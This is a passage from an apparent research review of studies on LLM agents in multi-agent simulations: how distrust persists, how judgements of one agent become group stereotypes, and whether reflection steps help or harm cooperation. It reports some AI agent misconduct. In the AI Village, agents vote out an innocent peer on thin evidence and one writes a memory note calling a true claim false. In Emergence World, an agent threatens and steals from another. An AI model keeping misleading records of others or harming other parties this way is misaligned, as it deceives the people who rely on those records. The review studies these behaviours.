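One of those pairs concerned a contract. The best policy was to keep the ordinary contract if the partner had succeeded and switch to performance-based pay if it had failed. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose performance-based pay after a success and a still more protective contract, with a guarantee, after a failure. They treated the two cases differently, but gave even the successful partner terms suited to one that had failed.

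The models also bought unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to test neither of the two partners, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 and Gemini in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved later decisions.

This complicates Chen's measure, since an agent may check a partner out of habit rather than suspicion. The memoryless baseline controls for a constant habit, but not for one that changes with the length or content of the prompt. *Building and Measuring Trust* (2025) also found that different measures of trust between language models, from explicit ratings to implicit signs in behaviour, were either weakly correlated or strongly negatively correlated. Suspicion that lasts for nine games by one measure might therefore end sooner, or never appear, by another.

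Better information about the partner did not reliably help. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence implied. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. An accurate opinion of Bob may not be enough to make an agent treat him properly. Each scenario ended after three decisions, so the benchmark doesn't test how an agent would treat a partner that had behaved well for weeks.

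### Simulations that last for weeks

Two projects have run agents long enough to study how long distrust lasts. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Four versions each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every agent's prompt had a relationships section that gave each acquaintance a label, such as "collaborator" or "rival", a level of trust and a reason. These entries are stored judgements in the strict sense, and the program showed them to the agent at every turn.

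The published results, however, do not show how long the judgements lasted. Akkil and colleagues report how many pairs included an agent that ever declared a relationship to the other (43 of a possible 90 in the Gemini town) and how varied the labels were. Neither figure shows whether an agent ever revised the label "rival" after the other agent behaved better, and they did not run a version of the town without the labels. The released logs might contain the answer.

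Kade, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the mixed town, committed three offences in 4,122 actions, all on day 10 and all against Flora, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and was still setting fires on day 12, so Kade was retaliating against ongoing conduct rather than holding a grudge over conduct that had ended.

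The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has kept a changing group of agents working together for more than a year. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that each agent updates a memory file after every 40 actions and condenses it when it grows too long. In March 2026 the agents built a computer game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into it. The group could vote out anyone it suspected.

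Agents became suspicious of each other on very little evidence. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky reports that technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, which the other agents found suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to see the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code, and the agents voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, although it was never a saboteur.

Another case comes closer to a lasting judgement. The agents voted out Claude Code after a technical failure, and the next day an administrator confirmed that the fault had been real. Kozobarich reports that the agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and that one of them recorded Claude Code in its memory as "falsely claiming platform issues". The note called a true claim false and left out the correction, so anyone reading it later would see only the accusation. This record survived contrary evidence,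 but Kozobarich doesn't report what happened to it afterwards or whether it changed how the agent treated Claude Code.

The rules of the game also made lasting distrust hard to observe. According to AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), the agents rolled dice for new roles every morning, and a vote excluded an agent only until the end of the day. As in Ellawela's Avalon games, an agent that had just been a saboteur was no more likely than the others to be one again. Neither project has yet documented an agent that kept distrusting a particular partner through weeks of good behaviour.

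## When does a judgement of one agent become a stereotype of a group?

Suppose an agent distrusts Bob, who belongs to the Blue team, and later meets Carol, a Blue it has never dealt with. Researchers use the word "stereotype" for three different things. The agent may hold a fixed view of Bob, which may be unfair but is based on his own conduct. It may distrust Carol because she is Blue like Bob. Or an agent that has never met a Blue may distrust Carol because its model learned in training to associate a label like hers with bad conduct. The first is not a stereotype in the strict sense, which requires a judgement based on a group, role or label.

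Readers often can't tell from an agent's words where its view of a group came from. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026), a study of an open social network for agents, includes the sentence "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory", which a language model classified as a negative claim about the competence of all humans. The agent that wrote it may have dealt with forgetful users, or its underlying model may have learned the idea in training.

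Carrying a view from Bob to Carol is not always a mistake. Suppose that in half of all teams every member cooperates 80% of the time, and in the other half every member cooperates 40% of the time. Before meeting any Blues, the agent should expect Carol to cooperate with probability 0.6. If Bob then defects once, the chance that the Blues are a good team falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the estimate for Carol becomes

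$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot 0.8 + \frac{3}{4}\cdot 0.4 = 0.5$$

If a program assigned the teams at random, Bob's defection would not be evidence about Carol, and the estimate for her should stay at 0.6. Agents in the escape-room game had another reason to check innocent teammates, because they often couldn't tell whose answer was wrong.

### A workplace of equals

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace in which all agents were equally capable. The agents had numbers instead of names and ran on the same model with the same neutral instructions. In each round, the simulation gave every agent a random job, such as data scientist, manager, rehabilitation counsellor or janitor, and every job had a 0.8 probability of success. The simulation then announced the results, and the agents discussed them in pairs, in small groups or with everyone. In some runs, a boss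 agent later took over assigning jobs, using the full history, while the probability of success stayed the same.

At the end of each phase the agents evaluated each other, and a model converted the evaluations into lists of who suited which job. Guo and Xu calculated four indices of stereotyping:

| Index | Calculation | Random jobs | Jobs assigned by a boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role stereotyping | Top category's share of the total score, times the natural logarithm of the number of categories | about 0.7 | about 0.9 |
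| Group bias | Share of evaluations that agree, times one minus the normalised entropy (spread) of the ratings | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Competence attribution | Gap between average ratings for high- and low-competence jobs, divided by the largest possible gap | 0.16–0.22 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Stereotype intensity | Distance from neutral on scales of warmth and competence | about 0.4 over all runs | generally higher, especially after round 16 |

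The gap in role stereotyping between the two conditions grew with the number of rounds. Within a single run, some pairs of agent and job had association scores of 0.8 to 1.0, but averaged over all runs, the scores were nearly uniform. The associations therefore formed during each run rather than from a standing preference for, say, agent 3 as a janitor. When Guo and Xu gave the agents names, ages, genders and descriptions of their looks, differences remained even after averaging. For example, Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 as a data scientist, which looks like a prejudice from training.

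The boss could have produced its effect without any prejudice. Suppose it leaves each agent in a job until the agent fails, which takes five rounds on average. By then the agent has four successes in that job and no record in any other, so colleagues who call it suited to the job are describing its record accurately.

Even random assignment produces some apparent specialisation. An agent that receives four random jobs from four equally common categories gets, on average, 53% of them from its most frequent category. If the evaluations reflected only those job counts, the role stereotyping index would be 0.53 × ln 4, or 0.74, about what Guo and Xu found with random jobs. After 16 jobs the index would be a little over 0.5, so chance explains less in longer runs. Guo and Xu did not compare the evaluations with a simple count of jobs done, or replace the boss with a fixed rule. Path-dependent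 assignment alone could therefore account for much of the pattern.

They also used a language model to check the logs for stereotyping. It flagged at least 98% of runs for every model family, with or without a boss, so we can't tell from its results what makes stereotyping worse.

These "stereotypes" are fixed views of individual agents, because they link each one to a job. Even the group bias index measures how much the agents agree with each other, not how they regard a group. The agents reasoned before acting but had no reflection step. They kept the full history of results and messages, so an opinion one agent expressed about another could still appear in later prompts.

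### Early luck in hiring

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, studied actual groups and compared the results with random choice. A model filled 40 vacancies in a fictional city, each time choosing among one candidate from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Every hire succeeded with probability 0.9. The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes and measured how strongly the model concentrated each group in particular classes:

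$$\text{SI} = 2 - \text{average over groups of } H(p_g)$$

Here *p_g* is the distribution of group *g*'s hires over the four classes and *H* is its entropy in bits. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly and 2 if each group gets only one class of job. Random hiring scored 0.25 rather than 0 because a handful of hires is rarely spread evenly. Human players scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39.

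In most conditions, different groups received the good jobs in different runs, which suggests that early results mattered more than associations with the invented names. This is closer to applying a judgement of Bob to Carol, because after one Weki succeeds as a janitor, the model hires the next Weki as a janitor too. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had made the same argument about people. The argument also resembles Denrell's account of partners whom nobody tries again.

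The model had no reflection step and worked from the running dialogue. Repeating its choices carried no penalty, since every candidate was equally good. The index measures hiring choices, not beliefs. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 0.1, the models explored more and usually sorted the groups less.

### Favouring an arbitrary group

In these experiments the decision-maker belonged to none of the groups. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 64 GPT-4o mini agents into two groups. Each agent distributed points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Lower-numbered columns favoured the first recipient, and column 7 was roughly neutral. The agents knew the recipients' groups but not their identities, and received nothing from their own choices.

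When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average column chosen was between 6.5 and 6.9. When the first recipient came from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average fell to between 2.8 and 4.7, depending on the table. The bias was strongest in the table where favouritism reduced the other group's points least. In that table, column 7 took two points from each recipient, while column 1 gave 19 to the first and took 14 from the second. Column 1 therefore also had a higher combined total, which may have made it more attractive.

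The bias disappeared when the agents learned that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Their average choices were then between 6.7 and 7.0, not significantly different from the same-group cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of fairness towards people that the model learned in training. The bias returned when the researchers planted doubts about whether the others were really human in the agents' profiles or memories.

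The bias did not start as a judgement of one member, because nobody in the other group had done anything to deserve worse treatment. Between groups of agents, it grew over repeated trials, and Wang and colleagues suggest that reflection and memory reinforced it. Their agents stored a short reflection after each trial, but the study did not test agents without this step. Agents with only a raw record of their earlier choices might have grown more biased in the same way, by repeating those choices. The planted doubts show that stored text can change how agents treat a group, but not that agents would write such text themselves.

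### When favouritism has a price

Labels may matter less when agents can keep what they don't give away. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had agents from two arbitrary groups divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. The agents could keep nothing in the first version, as in Wang and colleagues' study, but could keep points for themselves in the second. Among the 12 OpenAI models that showed a sizeable label effect, the median gap in favour of their own group fell from about six points in the first version to about two in the second.

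The groups' observed behaviour mattered more. A log of ten earlier rounds, in which agents had mostly favoured their own groups, widened the gap by a further 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of 15 models. The effect extended to strangers who had a group label but no record. The agents read the raw log, with no reflection step. The result depended partly on how the prompt was written, since rewriting it as plain prose removed the log's effect for GPT-4.1 mini.

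Chen then replaced the real logs with scripted ones. When everyone in the log split points equally, favouritism was close to zero. When the agents' own group had favoured the other group, the agents also favoured the other group, on all 15 models. Simple attachment to one's own group would not produce that reversal. The agents were copying a pattern of group behaviour and applying it to strangers based on their group label.

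In one test, each group favoured its own members, but a member of the agent's group had been stingy to the agent, while a member of the other group had been generous to it. With labels hidden, the 11 stronger models gave more to the generous outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the member of their own group. The stronger models could therefore let an individual's record override the group's.

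In the other test, a member of the agent's own group cheated. On 14 of 15 models, the agents then gave the cheater nothing, but their treatment of uninvolved members of the group changed by less than one point. At least in how they allocated points, the agents did not extend their judgement of the cheater to the whole group, though they did express less pride in it. The published result covers only the agent's own group, and agents might generalise more readily about outsiders.

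However, when two members repeatedly targeted an agent and the rest of the group went along with it, the agent cut its gifts even to uninvolved members on 12 of 15 models. Agents therefore seem to generalize from Bob to the Blues after repeated or collective conduct rather than after one incident. As in the example of good and bad teams, such conduct can be real evidence about other members.

### Personality labels and missing histories

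In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) varied both labels and history in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which separate "Thinking" from "Feeling" types, among other divisions. Agents saw their own personality description, their partner's type and the pair's past moves. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model.

Agents given a Feeling personality cooperated 76% of the time, and those given a Thinking personality 22%. Removing the history of past moves barely changed average cooperation, which was 49.0% with the history and 49.3% without it. But agents that saw the history could have cooperated more with some partners and less with others, which the averages would not show. The personality instructions may also have overwhelmed everything else in the prompt.

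The clearest evidence of stereotyping comes from agents with no personality of their own. These agents saw only their partner's type and the game history, and they tended to cooperate with "Feeling" partners and defect against "Thinking" ones. The partners had no personality instructions either, so the labels had no bearing on how they would play. Since the agents had no earlier experience of the types, the associations must have come from training. When the agents had no personality information, cooperation fell to 7.4%.

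Agents labelled "Feeling" also earned more, because partners cooperated more with them. The labelled agents' own moves then diverged, which Qiu attributes to the label shaping early moves that in turn shaped later ones. That explanation requires agents to respond to history, so the unchanged average in the main experiment can't mean that history never matters.

None of these versions had a reflection step. The ablation removed raw history, so it cannot show what a written judgement would have added or whether one would have reduced the label's influence.

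### Stereotypes in conversation

An agent might also acquire a stereotype from other agents. In Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, four agents discussed multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. The questions gave too little information to justify either of the two stereotyped answers, so the correct answer was always "Unknown". The agents answered separately, then exchanged answers and reasons for up to four turns. The researchers used four measures:

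| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Share of conversations that end with no agent giving a stereotyped answer |
| Emergence | Share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer first appears at a given turn |
| Propagation | Agents that switch to a stereotyped answer someone has already given, as a share of those who could |
| Amplification | Number of agents giving stereotyped answers now, divided by the number at the start |

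In the worst conditions, emergence reached about 70%, propagation exceeded 80% and amplification exceeded a factor of three. Emergence and propagation peaked in the first round of discussion. Robustness on one benchmark depended heavily on the style of discussion. GPT-4.1 mini agents representing the social groups in the question scored 0.84 when they cooperated, 0.78 when they debated and 0.27 when they competed for their groups, compared with 0.86 for a single agent.

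The small drop from 0.86 to 0.84 does not show that cooperative discussion increased bias. A conversation fails if any one of its four agents gives a stereotyped answer, so four agents have more chances to fail than one. If four agents each had a 0.864 chance of avoiding a stereotype, independently of one another, all four would do so only 56% of the time:

$$0.864^4 \approx 0.56$$

Agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the right comparison is somewhere between 0.56 and 0.86. The competitive result is far below this range and is much stronger evidence of a harmful effect, although those agents were instructed to advocate for their groups.

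The study also counts a switch to an answer already given in the conversation as "propagation", even if the agent would have changed its mind alone. Because the agents share a model, they may also share prejudices from its training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these shared stereotypes help the agents agree quickly. The agents reconsidered their answers between turns but had no long-term memory and no reflection step. The study therefore shows how existing prejudices can surface in conversation, but it doesn't show how a judgement of Bob could become a lasting belief about Blues.

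### What reflection could add

Agents can stereotype without reflecting, from a label or a raw log alone. Only Wang and colleagues' agents had a reflection step, and no experiment measured how much it contributed to stereotyping. There is therefore no direct evidence that reflection itself creates stereotypes, though it may make agents generalise sooner or keep a generalisation for longer.

Smallville's request for "high-level" insights might lead the model to write "Blues keep the money" instead of "Bob kept the money". The general sentence would be easier to retrieve when the agent meets Carol, another Blue, because the records of what Bob did don't mention her. Chen's agents had the whole log in their prompts, so retrieval could not have had this effect. Reflection might also prevent a stereotype if the model wrote "Bob keeps the money, but other Blues share it".

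Chen's scripted logs could be used to measure how much reflection contributes to stereotyping. All agents would receive the same log, but only some would also have a reflection on it. Each agent would then divide points between two strangers, one from each group.

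## Does reflection help or harm cooperation overall?

Unlike research on stereotyping, research on cooperation includes one experiment that removes the reflection step. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight models play a social dilemma with and without reflection. Without it, two models stopped cooperating altogether, five hardly changed, and one cooperated more.

### A favour that nobody can return

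In the donation game, a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gets 5. The same two agents never meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favour. A donor gains from giving only if other agents hear about it and are more generous to the donor later. Nine agents played 36 rounds, with each agent as the donor four times, and the researchers ran the game five times for each model.

After each round, the recipient wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. Every agent could read all the earlier messages. Suppose that donors give only to agents that nobody has accused of defecting. An agent that gives now can expect to alternate between paying the cost *c* as a donor and receiving the benefit *b* as a recipient. If it values each round at γ times the one before, this is worth

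$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

An agent that defects gets nothing, now or later. Giving is therefore at least as good as defecting whenever γ ≥ *c*/*b*, and *c*/*b* is 0.2 in this game. The instructions set γ at 0.99 and described the game as endless, so giving to keep a good reputation was easily worthwhile. But if everyone else defects regardless of gossip, an agent does best by defecting too, so both cooperation and defection are consistent with the theory.

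In the reflection step, the agent reviewed its own experience and the gossip, considered how to maximise its payoff, and stored the result. Two published examples of these reflections don't describe any other agent's character. In one, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode wrote that it would gain 1 point by defecting now but lose donations later. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite overlooked the gossip and concluded that defecting was best.

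The table shows how often donors gave:

| Model | Reflection, no gossip | Gossip and reflection | Gossip, no reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 100% |

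Without reflection, the average rate of giving across the eight models fell from 86% to 74%. Kimi and Qwen account for the whole drop. The average for the other six rose from 91% to 99%, mostly because of Gemini. Gemini's rise could be chance, because its results with reflection varied greatly between the five runs. Gemini also gave 91% of the time with reflection once the researchers removed some advice on finding equilibria, so reflection wasn't the only reason it had given less.

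Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip is the main cause of cooperation and that reflection only helps some weaker models. But agents also wrote their judgements of each other in the gossip, which the reflection ablation left in place. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew that 1 meant good. Even then, several models gave less than they had with full messages. Written judgements can therefore support cooperation, at least when agents share them.

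The ablation has two weaknesses. First, agents without reflection acted only on the current situation and the message log, so they may also have lost their private record of past rounds. Second, agents are asked in the published prompts to give a short justification and then an action in the same reply. The sample reflections read like these justifications, so removing the reflection step may have removed some thinking before the choice as well as the stored text.

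A high score also doesn't prove good judgement. In a separate test, agents with reflection gave less and less to a planted agent that always defected. Without reflection, Llama gave every time, but the ablation included no such defector, so we can't tell whether Llama would have refused one.

### Smallville's reflection step in a shared orchard

An earlier study, *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), put an architecture modelled on Smallville's into a social dilemma from Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios for groups of agents. Three agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gathered apples in an orchard. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and a tree that lost its last apple never recovered. An agent could zap a rival to remove it from the game for five steps.

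After every 30 observations, about three rounds, the model wrote three questions about them and then three insights. The program gave every memory the same importance rating, so a theft couldn't rank above a fair harvest for being more poignant. In Smallville, more poignant memories could rank higher.

Agents instructed to be cooperative gathered the fewest apples, and those with no assigned personality gathered the most. The cooperative agents rarely attacked, even when that was the only way to stop a rival from overharvesting. The instructions hardly changed how often agents went for the last apple on a tree.

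In another scenario, Mosquera and colleagues made an agent called Pedro selfish and told everyone so at the start. The other two agents aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro, compared with the 50% expected from random targeting. A judgement of a named agent can therefore direct punishment, but this one was true and came from the researchers. They never ran the agents without reflection, so their results don't show whether reflection helped.

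### What the agent reflects on

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, compared the effects of different reflective questions. They tried to reproduce two human experiments using GPT-4o agents. Before each decision, the model answered a set of questions, and the program added the answers to the prompt. The agents' memory held observations, so these answers were closer to fresh thinking than to stored reflections.

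In the first experiment, an agent decided how much of its money to send to a partner. The amount was tripled, and the partner chose how much to return. The sender knew whether the partner had earlier paid to punish someone selfish. When senders weren't asked about the partner, they sent 48% of their money to punishers and non-punishers alike. When they were first asked to consider what kind of person the partner was, they sent 50% to punishers and 41% to non-punishers, so judging the partner lowered trust in non-punishers more than it raised trust in punishers.

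The judgement was accurate, since non-punishers returned 45% of what they received and punishers 55%. But the extra caution probably cost the senders money. A non-punisher returned, for each dollar sent,

$$3 \times 0.45 = 1.35 \text{ dollars}$$

so sending more would have paid with either kind of partner, as long as the share they returned didn't depend on the amount.

In the second experiment, groups of four agents contributed points to a common pot, which was doubled and split equally among them, so each point an agent contributed returned only half a point to it. The groups played with no extra rules, with gossip, or with gossip and a vote to exclude someone. People had contributed most when they could exclude others, and their contributions had declined over time when they couldn't.

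Agents that were given personalities and asked the question about partners reproduced three of the six effects found in people. Adding a question about the best strategy for long-term earnings brought their behaviour much closer to people's. Contributions fell from round to round in the basic game, which they had not done before, and rose when agents could exclude each other. Asking about the agent's feelings did not help. Contributions then rose under all three sets of rules and were higher with gossip alone than with exclusion, the opposite of what people had done.

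Cross and colleagues were looking for agents that behaved like people rather than agents that cooperated the most. Strategic reflection was the more successful addition partly because it made agents stop contributing when free-riding was to their advantage. The effect of reflection on cooperation may therefore depend on the question agents reflect on and on what the rules reward.

### Cooperation can collapse without reflection

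Agents that read only raw history can end up in the same position as agents with a grudge. The games in *The Memory Curse* lasted up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. Copies of the same model played each other and saw a list of the most recent moves, from none to the last 80. They had no reflection step. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Four combinations show how much the effect varied:

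| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 93% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 100% | 100% |

The count of 18 includes small declines such as Mistral's. It also leaves out that most models cooperated very little when they had no history at all, an important exception to the rule that less memory is better.

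In the models' reasoning, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common as before. In one trust game, Gemma 3 12B tried cooperating to break a run of defections when it could see two rounds. When it could see 80, it noted that its partner "continues to consistently choose A1", the uncooperative move, and saw no reason to change. The model drew that conclusion afresh from the record, whereas a reflection step might have stored it.

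To separate the length of the history from its content, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the cooperation in all five models tested, and the recovery was smaller when more real rounds were left in, so length alone didn't cause the loss of cooperation. The agents were reading about a partner with an excellent record, so the result isn't quite evidence of forgiveness. The invented rounds also changed the agents' own past moves, so they may simply have continued their own pattern.

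*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) found a similar effect with much shorter histories. In the study, 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone near them on a flat surface, and could move towards or away from others. Each agent's prompt showed every neighbour's current strategy and up to three past encounters with that neighbour. In the main version, agents also had random scores for personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism.

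| Past encounters remembered | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

When agents had personalities, most of the fall in cooperation came from the first remembered encounter. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that disagreeable or anxious agents spread distrust, which longer memories then sustained. They describe cooperation as broadly maintained when agents had no personalities, although remembering three encounters still cut it by almost half.

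The agents had poor evidence to judge by. The program randomly made half of them defectors at the start and later flipped 3% of their choices, so the records contained defections that no agent had chosen. An agent with a longer memory could react to these defections for longer.

Agents with no memory cooperated most in Hishiki and colleagues' study but were among the least cooperative in *The Memory Curse*. The likely reason is that Hishiki and colleagues' agents could always see what their neighbours were currently doing, so "zero" memory was closer to one round of history. If so, in both studies a little information about a partner supports cooperation and more can undermine it. Any harm from reflection has to be measured against the decline that comes with more memory alone, because an agent that refuses to deal with Bob after reflecting might also have refused after reading the raw record.

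### Why "reflection" that cuts giving is a different matter

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) seems to show directly that reflection makes models selfish. In the study, GPT-4o played a single round of a public goods game with three other players. Each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pot that was doubled and split equally among all four. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials without a reflection step, and its cooperation rate fell by 57.7% when the researchers added one.

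The reflection step was one further instruction: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Here, "reflection" meant reconsidering an answer rather than judging past events. The model stored nothing for later, and it couldn't have formed a lasting negative judgement of the other players because they hadn't yet done anything.

The model also had a good reason to keep its points. A contribution of 100 returned only 50 to the contributor, whatever the others did, and nothing in the prompt promised a later round in which others might reciprocate. In the same game, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 20% of trials. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 93% with extended thinking and 99% without it, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

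The donation game suggests that thinking makes models follow incentives more closely rather than making them selfish. DeepSeek Reasoner never gave without gossip and always gave with it, because gossip made generosity benefit the giver. It also never gave when the researchers announced that the game would last a fixed number of rounds, a setting in which theory predicts defection throughout.

Reasoning before a move can still reduce cooperation when the agent sees a long history. In *The Memory Curse*, with 80 rounds of a trust game visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 7% of moves when it reasoned first and 100% when it gave only its move. This was the largest gap of any model, and GPT-OSS-120B cooperated slightly more in that game when it reasoned (7% against 2%). An ablation that removes both stored reflections and the reasoning that produces them could therefore mix the effects of the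 two.

### Cause, remedy or minor influence?

The evidence that reflection causes grudges is still weak. Chen's escape-room agents stayed wary of a partner after it failed, but they carried summaries and were not compared with agents that read the raw record instead. In the donation game, only Gemini cooperated much more without reflection, and its results were erratic.

Reflection might instead help with overlong histories, since it can replace 80 rounds with a sentence. *The Memory Curse* leaves summarisation to future work, and Hishiki and colleagues leave impressions in ordinary language to future work too. In the experiment with invented rounds, cooperation recovered although the history was as long as before, so a shorter text may not help if it keeps the conclusion that stopped the agent cooperating. Suppose Bob defected once by mistake and the two agents have retaliated ever since.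 The summary "Bob always defects" would prolong the conflict, but "Bob and I have been retaliating since one mistake" might prompt the agent to try to make peace.

A stored judgement could also cancel the benefit of a short memory. An agent that sees only the last two rounds no longer sees a defection after two more rounds. But if it also stores the sentence "Bob is untrustworthy", that judgement can remain in the prompt after the defection has dropped out.

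The best-supported account is that reflection matters less than the model's own disposition. When agents could gossip but knew that the donation game would end, GPT-4o mini still gave in 96% of rounds, while DeepSeek Reasoner, with the same instructions and reflection step, never gave. Reputation did affect GPT-4o mini's choices, since it gave far less often without gossip, but it kept giving when theory predicted that nobody would. Ellawela's Avalon games also suggest a minor role for stored judgements, since notes on other players made no clear difference to which side won. *The Memory Curse* reports an experiment that trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in the trust game, which it had not been trained on, rose from 35% to 100%. However, 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model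 may have learned to cooperate regardless. It also played against copies of itself, so the experiment doesn't show how it would treat a persistent defector.

Disposition can't explain everything, because Kimi and Qwen gave about 70% of the time with reflection and never without it. They may have needed to work out in writing that a good reputation would benefit them. If so, the reflections that helped were about their own interests, and a judgement of another agent, such as "Bob is untrustworthy", could have a different effect.

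## Do people's judgements of each other harden in the same way?

Park hoped that simulated societies would help social scientists understand how large groups of people behave. If two agents in such a society fall out and stay hostile, a social scientist might draw conclusions about human feuds. Whether those conclusions are right depends partly on whether people form and keep judgements of each other as agents do. Psychologists were studying how people do this long before language models existed.

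### Judging at the time and judging afterwards

When people are asked whether Bob is trustworthy, they can report any opinion they formed while dealing with him. If they never considered the question, they have to think back over what he did. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The relationship between memory and judgment*, call an opinion formed during the events "on-line" and one worked out later "memory-based".

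Hastie and Park used this distinction to explain why studies of impressions, attitudes and legal blame had rarely found a strong link between what people remembered and what they concluded. This was puzzling because people who dislike Bob should remember more bad things about him than good ones. According to Hastie and Park, the link appears in memory-based judgements, because people then judge from whatever comes to mind. In on-line judgements the correlation is usually about zero.

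A running average shows how opinion and memory can separate. Suppose a person scores each day on which Bob shares the money as +1 and each day on which he keeps it as −1, and updates the average *J* after each day's score *x*:

$$J_n = J_{n-1} + \frac{x_n - J_{n-1}}{n}$$

The update requires the old average and the number of days, but not the earlier days themselves. After four good days and one bad one, the average is 0.6. A month later the person may remember only the bad day, because it was unusual, but still think fairly well of Bob.

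On-line judgements usually don't correlate with what a person remembers, but they can. The person's opinion can influence which events they store or recall, which makes memory and judgement agree. They may instead pay special attention to events that don't fit the opinion and remember those best, which makes memory and judgement disagree.

Memory and judgement may also be less separate than they looked. In *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, Moser (1992) found no link between people's judgements and their recall of the facts they had been given, but did find one using a measure of memory based on material that people generated themselves. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* also argues that earlier measures were too narrow to detect the link.

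An agent that reads only the raw history makes a memory-based judgement every time. An agent with a running summary comes closest to judging on-line, because it revises the summary after each episode. Smallville's reflection step combines the two. The model forms a judgement from retrieved records, sometimes long after the events, but the agent can later use the stored judgement without going back to those records.

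### Do people look back at the evidence?

The psychologists Stanley Klein, Judith Loftus and Jeffrey Sherman used reaction times to find out whether people consult particular memories when they judge someone. People retrieve a memory faster if they have just used it, so if deciding whether Bob is kind brings his kind acts to mind, they should then be quicker to recall one of those acts. If they instead consult a separate summary, such as "Bob is kind", the decision should not speed up their recall.

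In *Development and Representation of Personality Impressions*, Sherman and Klein (1994) had 174 students read about an invented man, also called Bob. One group read about two mildly kind acts, such as letting another car into a line of traffic, and two mildly intelligent ones. The other group read about eight of each. Each student then either decided whether a word ("kind" or "intelligent") described Bob or thought of a definition of that word. Finally, each student recalled an act of Bob's that matched the word.

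Students who had read about two acts of each kind took 4.5 seconds to recall one after judging Bob and 6.2 seconds after defining the word. Those who had read about eight took 4.3 and 4.4 seconds. Judging Bob therefore sped up recall only for students who knew little about him. Sherman and Klein conclude that people judge a new acquaintance by remembering specific acts, but later rely on a summary stored separately from those acts.

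In an earlier experiment by Klein, Loftus and others, people judged how well traits described their mothers. Making this judgement helped them recall an example of the trait, except when the trait described their mother very well. They had presumably seen their mothers' most typical traits often enough to form summaries of them.

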